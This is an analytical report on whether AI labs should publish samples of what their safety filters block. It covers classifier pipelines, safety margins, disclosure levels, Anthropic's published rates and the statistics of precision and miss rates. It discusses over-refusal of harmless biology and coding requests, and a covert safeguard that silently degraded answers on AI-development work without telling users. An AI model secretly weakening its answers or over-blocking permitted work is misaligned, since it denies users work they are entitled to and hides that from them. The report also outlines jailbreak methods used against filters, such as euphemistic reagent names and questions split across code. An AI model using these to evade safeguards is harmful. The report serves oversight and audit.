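# Should AI labs publish samples of what their safety filters block?

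## How safety filters block requests, and what publishing samples would mean

A safety filter is an automated check, outside the main AI model, that can stop or reroute a user's request or the model's answer. Most safety filters are classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and blocked. Labs use them to prevent a few kinds of serious harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they also block some ordinary programming and medical questions. The lab can see every block, while users see only their own and outsiders see almost none.

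If labs published a random sample of the material their filters block, researchers could check whether a filter blocks too much and whether it treats some users worse than others. The sample would also give attackers some idea of where the boundary lies between blocked and allowed requests. It could also expose the people who wrote the requests, who may have pasted in their medical history or their employer's source code.

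In June 2026 a smaller version of this dispute broke out over a filter that users could not see. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5. Citing the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Willison (2026) pointed out in the blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models and would not notify the user. After an outcry, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff", and the company made these blocks visible. Its developer account, ClaudeDevs, warned in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that visible safeguards are "easier to work around", so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. If notifying one user makes a filter easier to work around, publishing a sample of many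 blocks would probably make it easier still.

A false positive is a request that a filter blocks but was not meant to block, and a false negative is one that it was meant to block but lets through.

### The path of a request

Anthropic has published enough about its filters for an outsider to follow a request through them. Suppose a user asks Claude why a program keeps crashing and attaches the code. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including the message, stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block.

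*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two filters. One of them, an input classifier, scores the prompt. If the prompt passes, it goes to the main model, which may still refuse because its developers trained it to turn down dangerous requests. Such a refusal is different from a block by a filter, but the terms are not used consistently. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, uses "refusal" for the filter's blocks. OpenAI separates the two in its testing. It ran the main safety evaluations for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the model without the surrounding safeguards, so those scores don't reflect any safety the filters add or any requests they wrongly block.

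If the model answers, an output classifier scores the answer as it appears, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and cuts it off once the score passes a limit. The user may already have half an answer by then. Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by red-teaming (deliberate attempts, by staff or invited outsiders, to make a system produce what it should not). They found a software bug that had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. So an auditor would want to know both what the filter flagged and what the user received.

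In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced this pair of filters with a classifier that scores questions and answers together. The earlier output classifier scored answers without the questions, and attackers exploited this by, for instance, getting the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The new system also works in two stages to reduce computation. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the main model's internal activations, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. A weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier) then determines whether a request is blocked. In a month's trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, or about one in 110 of those the probe had escalated. A sample of blocked requests would leave out the other 109, which the probe escalated but the system let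 through. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's filters as also having two tiers, the first of which sorts by topic.

When a filter blocks a request, the system may send it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Claude's own apps do this by default and show a notice, while developers who build on the model have to switch it on. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no fallback. For developers who have switched fallbacks on, the later turns of a conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. No filter fires on those turns, so a count of blocks understates how much of the conversation the weaker model handled. The count can also overstate this, because a single turn by an AI agent with several subagents can set off several blocks.

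Some checks come only afterwards. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days to look for patterns that no single request reveals, such as hundreds of slight variations on one prompt. Approved staff can read a conversation if, for example, automated systems flag it. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, users who repeatedly break the rules may temporarily get more sensitive filters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a similar adjustment to the main model's own refusals for users it considers potentially high risk. The last step is a ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for breaches of any of its terms between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Because filters and refusals can vary by user, the same request can be allowed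 from one account and blocked from another, which would look arbitrary or biased in a published sample without account histories.

### From written rules to a block

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons example, the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the harmful list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests in all these categories, along with harmless and harmful answers to them. Other software translates and paraphrases the examples and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The researchers add harmless text collected from contractors,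 not users, and train the classifier on all of this material.

So the examples are largely model-generated imitations of what people ask. Real requests are messier, and Cunningham and colleagues say that training data closer to real traffic could improve their classifiers. This is some reason to think real blocked requests would show errors that invented ones do not.

After each token, the trained output classifier estimates *p*(harmful | text so far), the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. The lab picks a threshold, and the filter blocks the answer when the estimate exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongly blocked requests. One limit was that the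 rate of wrongly blocked requests could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection.

These choices greatly affect how much a filter blocks. The red-teamed prototype was tuned for robustness and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The team then expanded the harmless rules, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more widely, and the refusal rate fell to about 1.74% under the same constitution.

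Limits of this kind apply to the average across all conversations, and few people discuss chemistry with a chatbot. The same researchers report that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions. A filter can therefore meet its overall limit and still regularly block harmless questions from chemists.

### The safety margin

Labs also block some requests they believe are harmless. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign". It calls this band of requests the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, the filter misses fewer harmful requests. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets slightly past the filter's boundary only gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

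Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls that took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic said the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work of the kind the filter blocks out of caution. The company still trained a new classifier, which stops the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

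The margin matters most where work is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. In July 2026 Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It expects to allow many low-risk requests, such as testing encryption protocols for research, but still blocks "a large fraction" of them. It went further in biology, releasing Fable 5 with almost all biology queries deliberately blocked, as it acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier only in August, to let more everyday health questions through.

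This makes "false positive" ambiguous. For example, someone who asked Fable 5 in June to interpret a lab result got the weaker model instead. The question was harmless, but the classifier worked as intended, because Anthropic had meant to block nearly all of biology. Anthropic uses the term both ways in the August post, first for blocks of content outside the classifier's scope and later for blocks of low-risk requests inside the margin. A lab that counted only unintended blocks could report a very low error rate even if it blocked a great many harmless requests. To tell which kind of false positive a block was, a reader needs both the text of the request and the rules in force that day, including where the lab had drawn the margin.

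### The record that a block leaves

A full record of one block would hold:

- the prompt;
- the context, meaning earlier turns, files, search results and any instructions from the developer of the app;
- the output so far, if the filter cut off an answer midway;
- the classifier's score, which is hard to interpret without the threshold;
- the category, such as "cyber" or "bio";
- the action taken: a plain block or a fallback, and to which model.

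When a filter blocks a request, developers who build on Claude get a response with the category, usually a one-line explanation, token counts and the name of the model that answered, according to Anthropic's documentation. The documented response has no field for the filter's score or the passage that triggered it.

The lab holds more, but not for every request. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for inputs and outputs that its systems flag as violating its usage policy, and seven years for the classification scores. It is unclear whether a harmless request in the safety margin counts as a violation. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their text. The 30-day rule overrides these agreements only for the most capable models, and some organisations are exempt. Any sample of stored text would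 therefore underrepresent the customers with the strictest privacy terms.

### Five levels of disclosure

"Publishing samples" can mean several things, and labs can also disclose a good deal without releasing any real request.

1. **Descriptions of categories.** The lab tells the public what kinds of request it means to block. Anthropic's four classes of cybersecurity use are an example. Outsiders learn the intention and can argue with it.
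2. **Counts and rates.** The lab reports how often its filters fire, as Anthropic did when it stated that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. More informative figures require someone to judge the blocked requests. Precision is the share of blocked requests that the filter was right to block. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless requests that it blocks.
3. **Invented or paraphrased examples.** The lab writes specimens of blocked requests, or rewords real ones until nobody can recognise the sender. Readers get a concrete sense of the boundary, but the lab picks what they see.
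4. **Real samples for vetted outsiders.** Approved researchers or auditors examine actual blocked requests under conditions that the lab or a regulator sets, and publish their findings without the requests. This is vetted access.
5. **Real samples in public.** Anyone can download them.

At the last two levels, how the lab chooses the sample matters. A representative sample is drawn by a known random procedure, so that rates in the sample estimate rates in the whole. Real examples are easy to find without such a sample. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that users were soon posting their blocked requests online. These posts show that particular blocks happened, but not how common they are, because people tend to post the absurd blocks and not the ones they deserved.

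### What an audit would look for

The most obvious fault is over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking requests that the system should have answered. Judging which requests it should have answered is a matter of policy as much as accuracy. An auditor may agree that a request fell inside the safety margin and that the classifier worked as designed, but still conclude that the margin is too wide.

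Bias is a difference in treatment that the risk does not justify. A filter might block a question in one language and allow the same question in another, or block a hospital's security staff more often than a bank's for the same work. A single case rarely proves bias, because account history or an attached file may explain the difference. An auditor therefore needs many comparable requests with their context.

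A coverage gap is a kind of harmful request, or a language or format, that the filter regularly misses. The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers had a coverage gap for disguised requests. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. The team discovered this gap through red-teaming. A sample of blocked requests would hardly have revealed it, because the filter had allowed the attacks that worked.

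## What labs disclose about blocked requests today

AI labs publish a fair amount about what their filters are meant to stop, but very little about what they stop in practice. Most of what they publish is category descriptions (the first level of disclosure) and counts or rates (the second). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is the best-documented case, but even there outsiders have no representative sample of blocked requests to check the company's figures against.

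### What the filters should block

At launch, Anthropic named three areas in which classifiers would send requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). After the June suspension, it published a much more detailed list for cybersecurity, with dozens of examples in four classes.

| Class | Examples | What the filter should do |
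|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, evading antivirus software, phishing that delivers malware | block all |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, security assessments of industrial control systems | block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | allow many, but still block a large fraction |
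| Benign | debugging, managing patches, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | allow |

This is first-level disclosure, but it is useful. A programmer whose debugging request triggers a fallback can use the list to show that Anthropic did not mean to cover it. Anthropic says such blocks are probably false positives caused by the safety margin. The company also named some activities outside the filter's scope, including scams that involve no malware, cheating in games and solving captchas. If the filter lets such a scam through, that isn't a gap in its coverage, though a different classifier may be responsible for scams.

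The boundaries between the classes are harder to apply. Debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse engineering it is benign, even though that often means running it in a debugger. Looking for vulnerabilities is high-risk if other widely available models could not find the same flaw and low-risk if they could, so an outsider judging one of these blocks would have to know what those models could do on that date. A filter that reads only text can rarely verify who is doing a penetration test or under what authorisation, and according to Anthropic, those are the differences between legitimate and harmful testing.

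Anthropic gave no error rates for the four classes, so readers can't tell whether the "large fraction" of low-risk requests that the filter blocks is 30% or 90%. Users can report wrong blocks through a feedback button, and security researchers can submit jailbreaks, which Anthropic proposes to grade on a severity scale. These reports go to the company, not to the public.

### How often the filters fire

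Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 0.05% for an earlier filter. The two figures measure different things, so the roughly hundredfold difference between them doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards are worse.

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| under 5% | sessions in which a safeguard triggers | Fable 5's visible filters at launch |
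| about 0.03% | traffic affected (an estimate) | Fable 5's hidden safeguard on AI development |
| 0.38% | increase in refusals of harmless queries | first Constitutional Classifiers |
| 0.05% | harmless queries refused | newer Constitutional Classifiers, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| about 85% | fall in biology-related fallbacks | Fable 5's August biology update |

A session can be a single question or a whole day of programming. If a filter blocks each query independently with probability *p*, the share of *n*-query sessions with at least one block is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A session rate of 5% therefore means that about 0.5% of queries are blocked if sessions have ten queries each, and about 0.1% if they have fifty. A filter that blocks 0.05% of queries would interrupt about 2.5% of fifty-query sessions.

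So the real gap between the two filters could be closer to twofold than a hundredfold. This calculation is rough because real blocks aren't independent, the Fable 5 filters cover many more subjects, and Anthropic gave no typical session length with its 5% figure. "Traffic" is even vaguer, since it could mean requests or tokens.

The session figure also understates how much of the conversation the weaker model handles. After a fallback, Claude's apps stay on that model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

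The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions pointed out that an average over all users is not much help to those whose work triggers the filter. Anthropic warns that even people doing routine security tasks should expect high fallback rates, but it doesn't give a number. Some outside evidence comes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a plain average across tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. That is at least three times the rate Anthropic reported for sessions, though a benchmark of difficult tasks doesn't represent typical use.

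### How often the filters are wrong

The clearest published error rates are for the Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. The newer version refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop. That calculation is correct only if the 0.38% means percentage points, since 0.05 is 87% less than 0.38.

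Anthropic gives 0.05% as the newer system's false positive rate, but in their paper on the system, Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the share of all requests that the system flagged. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the number is best read as an upper limit on the false positive rate. If nearly all the flagged requests were harmless, the false positive rate was probably close to 0.05%, but the filter's precision was very poor. Otherwise, the false positive rate was lower than Anthropic claims. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged requests to find out which is true.

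Anthropic relies on red-teaming to find harmful requests that its filters miss. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the newer system, made 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 per thousand queries. The denominator is attempts by testers rather than harmful requests from users, so the figure isn't an ordinary false negative rate. An attacker also wouldn't necessarily need 198,000 tries, because anyone who learns a working technique can reuse it.

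Outside testers in a bug bounty for Fable 5 spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. In an external partner's tests, the model complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These results are good, but they concern requests that testers thought of, so they don't show what share of real harmful requests gets through. They also don't cover harmless requests.

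For newer models, Anthropic has published comparisons but not the underlying rates. The Fable 5.1 system card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The Opus 5 system card says that model's rate of refusing benign requests is among the lowest of any recent model. These comparisons can help customers choose between models, but customers can't use them to estimate how many of their own requests will fail.

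Anthropic evidently has more precise figures, including estimated false positive rates by category, but gives customers only a ranking. When a filter blocks a Fable 5 request before any output appears, the company charges for the request if the filter is the one for biology, distillation or AI development. It says on its help page that these categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for cybersecurity blocks at that stage, which suggests that the cybersecurity filter makes more mistakes. Customers may still have to pay for harmless biology questions that are blocked.

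Low block rates can also mean that a filter isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months and that Anthropic disclosed it in an August 2026 risk report. No count or sample of blocked requests would have revealed the lapse, because a filter that is off blocks nothing. An auditor would also need to know what share of traffic passed through each filter.

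### The August biology update

On 7 August Anthropic announced the retrained biology filter for Fable 5. In its testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The company gave no starting rate, so the new rate could be, for example, 0.3% of sessions (down from 2%) or 0.03% (down from 0.2%).

A fall in blocks alone doesn't show that a filter has become more accurate. Anthropic could have achieved the same reduction just by raising the classifier's threshold, which would also have let more harmful requests through. It says it retrained the classifier on a rewritten constitution, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and verified that the filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. This is plausible, because the original filter was so broad that it blocked many harmless requests. But "generally" could mean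 99% or 90% of the time, and the difference matters a great deal in this field.

Anthropic left three things unpublished:

- the constitution itself;
- real examples of requests that the old filter blocked and the new one allows;
- a miss rate, meaning the share of harmful biology requests that the new filter lets through.

Anthropic says that healthcare professionals will get more help with clinical tasks and that toxicology still triggers a fallback. A doctor's question about treating a poisoned patient falls into both categories. Without access to the constitution's rules, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether blocking that question is a mistake or intended.

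Real examples would let outside biologists check whether the requests behind the 85% were harmless. These requests would also be among the safer blocked ones to publish, since Anthropic has already decided that its most capable public model may answer them. But the examples would still help an attacker work out what the filter still blocks, and many would contain health details. Publishing a miss rate would carry less risk because it reveals no requests, but the rate depends on the test set, so Anthropic would have to describe that too.

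### The safeguard that users could not see

All the disclosures so far concern filters that notify the user. Anthropic's safeguard on AI development work did not notify users until Anthropic made it visible after protests in June. According to a passage the blogger thezvi quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers less effective instead of falling back to another model. It would do this through methods such as modifying the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations as it ran, or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

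Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of it. The share would be lower if they were heavier users, as they may well have been. Either way, the safeguard would have often affected AI researchers at a few organisations and almost no one else.

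Anthropic technically disclosed all this. It gave the purpose, the methods and an estimated rate, which covers the first two levels. But Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page system card. Anthropic defended enforcing the restriction this way, saying it avoided accelerating the companies most willing to break its terms. This defence has some merit, since a developer who sees a block can rephrase the request until it passes.

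The drawback of a silent filter is that users can't check it. When a visible filter makes a mistake, the user knows that something happened and can complain, post the request online or try another model. If the filter is silent, the user gets a poor answer and can't tell whether the filter weakened it or the model was wrong, so the complaints and screenshots that usually provide evidence of over-refusal never appear.

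An outsider could try to detect the safeguard by sending pairs of similar programming tasks, with one task in each pair framed as AI development, and comparing the quality of the answers. This would take many tests, and the answers might differ only because AI development is harder. A better test would compare Fable 5 with and without the safeguard, but only Anthropic could run it.

Outside checks were also needed more than usual because this filter protected Anthropic's competitive position as well as public safety. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. A lab loses customers if it blocks too many biology questions, but it may benefit from blocking too many questions from rival developers. The distillation filter raises the same concern.

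AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the visible cybersecurity and biology filters were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and that the hidden filter was the damaging part. Anthropic reversed course within 48 hours, according to thezvi. According to the change log in Anthropic's revised system card, *Claude Fable 5*, the AI-development safeguards no longer differ in nature from the model's other safeguards.

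### Bans, appeals and misuse reports

Anthropic also publishes counts of banned accounts in its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages on its safety practices. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. In its January update, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. The count then rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

These figures count banned accounts, not blocked requests. A banned account may have triggered a filter thousands of times or never, since bans can follow from breaches that no safety filter looks for, such as using Claude from an unsupported region. If a filter sends a nurse's question about a virus to a weaker model, the figures don't include her because she keeps her account.

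The appeals figures give some evidence about mistakes. In the first half of 2025, banned users filed 35,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned about 1,000 bans, or 3% of the appeals. In the first half of 2026, there were 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, or about 11%, according to the July count in Anthropic (2026). The higher share could mean that Anthropic banned more people wrongly, that it reviewed appeals more carefully, or that different people appealed. It isn't an error rate for bans, since most banned users never appeal and some surely run throwaway accounts. Still, no comparable figure exists for Fable 5's blocks. Users can send feedback on a block, but Anthropic's help page offers no formal appeal and no ruling on whether the filter was wrong.

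The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers for automated detection are Claude models, either given special instructions or fine-tuned for the task, and that several can monitor a conversation at once for different kinds of harm. The company also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material.

The overview gives no accuracy figure and refers readers to separate data templates that EU rules prescribe. Any error rate in those templates would be a poor guide to Fable 5's filters, because the data cover May to December 2025, before the model's release, and only the Claude.ai features that the EU law applies to. Anthropic also notes that the format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

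Misuse reports come closer to showing what real dangerous requests look like. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. These belong at the third level because Anthropic chooses them and describes them in its own words. Readers can learn from them how attackers operate, but because the cases are chosen for their seriousness, a lab has no reason to include harmless requests that its filters blocked by mistake.

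### OpenAI, Google and the Transparency Index

The most systematic comparison between labs is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which a group led from Stanford scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 companies an average score of about 41, down from 58 the year before. Two of the indicators directly concern blocked requests.

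One of Wan and colleagues' five indicators on acceptable use is whether a developer discloses statistics on how it enforces its acceptable use policy. They modelled these indicators partly on the reports that social media platforms publish. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point by disclosing 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals. So a lab can meet this indicator without revealing how many requests its filters block. It can even earn the point by stating that it doesn't enforce its policy. Anthropic was the only company to meet all five indicators.

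The other indicator requires "a representative, anonymized dataset classifying queries into usage categories". The scorers accept aggregated data, and access may be limited to researchers, so a developer can meet it without publishing a sample of queries. Anthropic met it with its Economic Index, which sorts conversations by the kind of work involved, and with Clio, its system for summarising usage. Neither had to include blocked requests. The business-software company Writer also met the indicator, since it scored full marks on usage data, while Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored nothing there.

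The indicator shows that labs can describe a large body of private conversations without publishing them. Anthropic could presumably apply the same methods to blocked requests and report, for example, what share of cybersecurity blocks came from debugging and what share from writing exploits. Outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's own software to categorize the requests correctly, but they would learn much more than they do from a single average.

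OpenAI's score fell from 49 to 35 in the same year, and part of the change concerns filters. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described how classifiers identified possible violations, how human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right content, and how repeated violations led to warnings, suspensions or bans. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for the later model o3. OpenAI mentioned there that o3 can refuse to call the image generator for a prompt that may break the rules, but this is a refusal by the model itself, not a block by the filters around it.

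However, OpenAI was one of three companies, along with Anthropic and IBM, that published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. Google did not. It acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and gave reasons for some of them, including trade secrets and the risk that outsiders could reverse engineer its systems. No company released what others would need to reproduce its tests of safeguards.

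These scores are over a year old and cover OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, not their current models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* is more recent, but its main safety scores leave out the filters.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Anthropic published its framework, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, according to the company's *Voluntary Commitments*. The law does not require samples of blocked requests, and developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety.

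The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Seven of the 13 companies in the index had fully signed it by late 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Developers of the most capable models have to describe their safeguards, but mainly in reports to the EU's AI Office. Wan and colleagues quote a passage in which signatories "are encouraged to consider" releasing some of their documentation to the public, and the code doesn't ask for samples either.

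Both sets of rules focus on severe harm, so they address filters that miss dangerous requests. A lab can block every question about viruses and still comply fully. If anything, the rules give labs a reason to block more borderline requests, because a missed attack could lead to an investigation, while wrongly blocking a thousand students would not.

*AI Transparency*, from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, proposes that Congress go further and require developers to publish specifications of how their systems should behave, safety plans, evaluation results and reports of serious incidents. Companies would still set their own limits on what their systems do, but they would have to disclose them. Customers could then use this information to choose between products, and courts could compare a company's safeguards with those disclosed by the rest of the industry.

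This argument does apply to over-refusal and bias. One of the institute's main examples is Google's image generator, which refused to create images of white people in February 2024. Users noticed because the results were so odd. The institute argues that similar choices about politics or policy would be much harder to spot, and that even companies that publish specifications leave out the detail needed to check behaviour against them. That is a good reason to want real examples, but the institute asks only for documents and test results. Customers would also struggle to compare products if one lab reported blocks per session and another per query.

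Its most serious example is a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, which alleges that OpenAI's systems correctly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and did nothing further. The public learned of this only through the litigation. A sample of blocked requests would not have included those messages, because the system flagged them without blocking them.

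## What a sample of blocked requests can and cannot measure

A random sample of blocked requests can show what share of a filter's blocks were correct and what kinds of harmless requests it stops. The sample can't show how many harmful requests got through, because it contains only blocked requests. It is also weak evidence about bias unless the lab releases other data with it. These measurements all depend on judging which requests were harmful, and experts often disagree about that.

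### Four outcomes and three rates

Every request that a filter checks has one of four outcomes:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Allowed | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from these counts, and outsiders need different data for each.

| Rate | Formula | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
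| Precision: the share of blocks that were right | TP / (TP + FP) | a random sample of blocks |
| False positive rate: the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks | FP / (FP + TN) | the same sample, plus the total numbers of blocks and requests |
| Miss rate: the share of harmful requests that the filter allows | FN / (TP + FN) | all of the above, plus a random sample of allowed requests |

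Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is a poor substitute for these rates when harmful material is rare. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the term. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the term should mean precision and recall (recall is one minus the miss rate). They built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million news comments, about 6% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

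### A hypothetical day of traffic

Suppose a filter checks 10 million requests in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones. These rates are close to what Sharma and colleagues measured for the first Constitutional Classifiers, which stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The figure of 1,000 harmful requests is an assumption. Assume, for now, that everyone agrees on which requests are harmful.

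| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 39,996 | 40,946 |
| Allowed | 50 | 9,959,004 | 9,959,054 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter's precision is 950 / 40,946, or 2.3%. It blocks about 42 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. A critic could truthfully say that almost 98% of its blocks are mistakes, and the lab could truthfully say that 99.6% of harmless requests get through. Whether 42 wrong blocks are too many depends on what the filter is preventing. They might be acceptable to stop a request about biological weapons, but probably not to stop one about cheating at a video game.

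Suppose the lab publishes a random sample of 1,000 blocks. On average, 23 of the blocked requests will be harmful. The standard error of the estimated precision is √(0.023 × 0.977 / 1,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, so in about 95% of such samples the estimate will fall between roughly 1.4% and 3.3%. That range is wide relative to the true value of 2.3%, but narrow enough to show that most blocks are wrong. A sample of about 4,000 blocks would usually put the estimate within a fifth of the true value.

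If the lab also publishes its totals, readers can estimate the false positive rate much more closely. Between 96.7% and 98.6% of the 40,946 blocks were wrong, or about 39,600 to 40,400 requests. Divided by the total of 10 million requests, both figures round to 0.40%. Strictly, the divisor should be the number of harmless requests, but so few requests are harmful that the difference is negligible. Without the totals, nobody could tell from the sample whether the filter wrongly blocks 400 requests a day or 400,000.

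The sample is also good for finding out what kinds of requests the filter wrongly blocks. If a tenth of the wrong blocks are chemistry homework, about 98 homework questions will appear in the sample, and readers could estimate the share as 8% to 12%. They could also read the questions, and would learn more from them than from a rate.

Precision is a bad way to compare labs, though, because it depends on the users as well as the filter. If 10,000 of the day's requests were harmful instead of 1,000, the same filter would have a precision of 19%. A lab that attracts more attackers would therefore appear to have a better filter. With 1,000 harmful requests, precision would also rise, to about 16%, if the filter wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, the rate Cunningham and colleagues reported for the newer classifiers.

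Small samples can also make published rates look more exact than they are. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points.

### Why finding no misses proves little

To estimate the miss rate, someone has to review requests that the filter allowed. In the hypothetical day, about one in 200,000 allowed requests is harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 will contain no misses about 99.5% of the time.

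If *n* random items contain no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". It comes from finding the rate *p* that gives a 5% chance of seeing no cases: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If reviewers read 1,000 allowed requests and find no misses, the upper limit is 0.3%, or almost 30,000 of the day's allowed requests. The filter caught about 950 harmful requests, so a sample with no misses would be consistent with a filter that misses 97% of harmful requests. To lower the limit to 50 misses a day, reviewers would have to read about 600,000 allowed requests and find no misses.

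The same rule is more useful for blocks because there are so few of them. If a random sample of 1,000 blocks contains no questions of a certain kind, that kind probably makes up less than 0.3% of all blocks, or fewer than about 120 a day.

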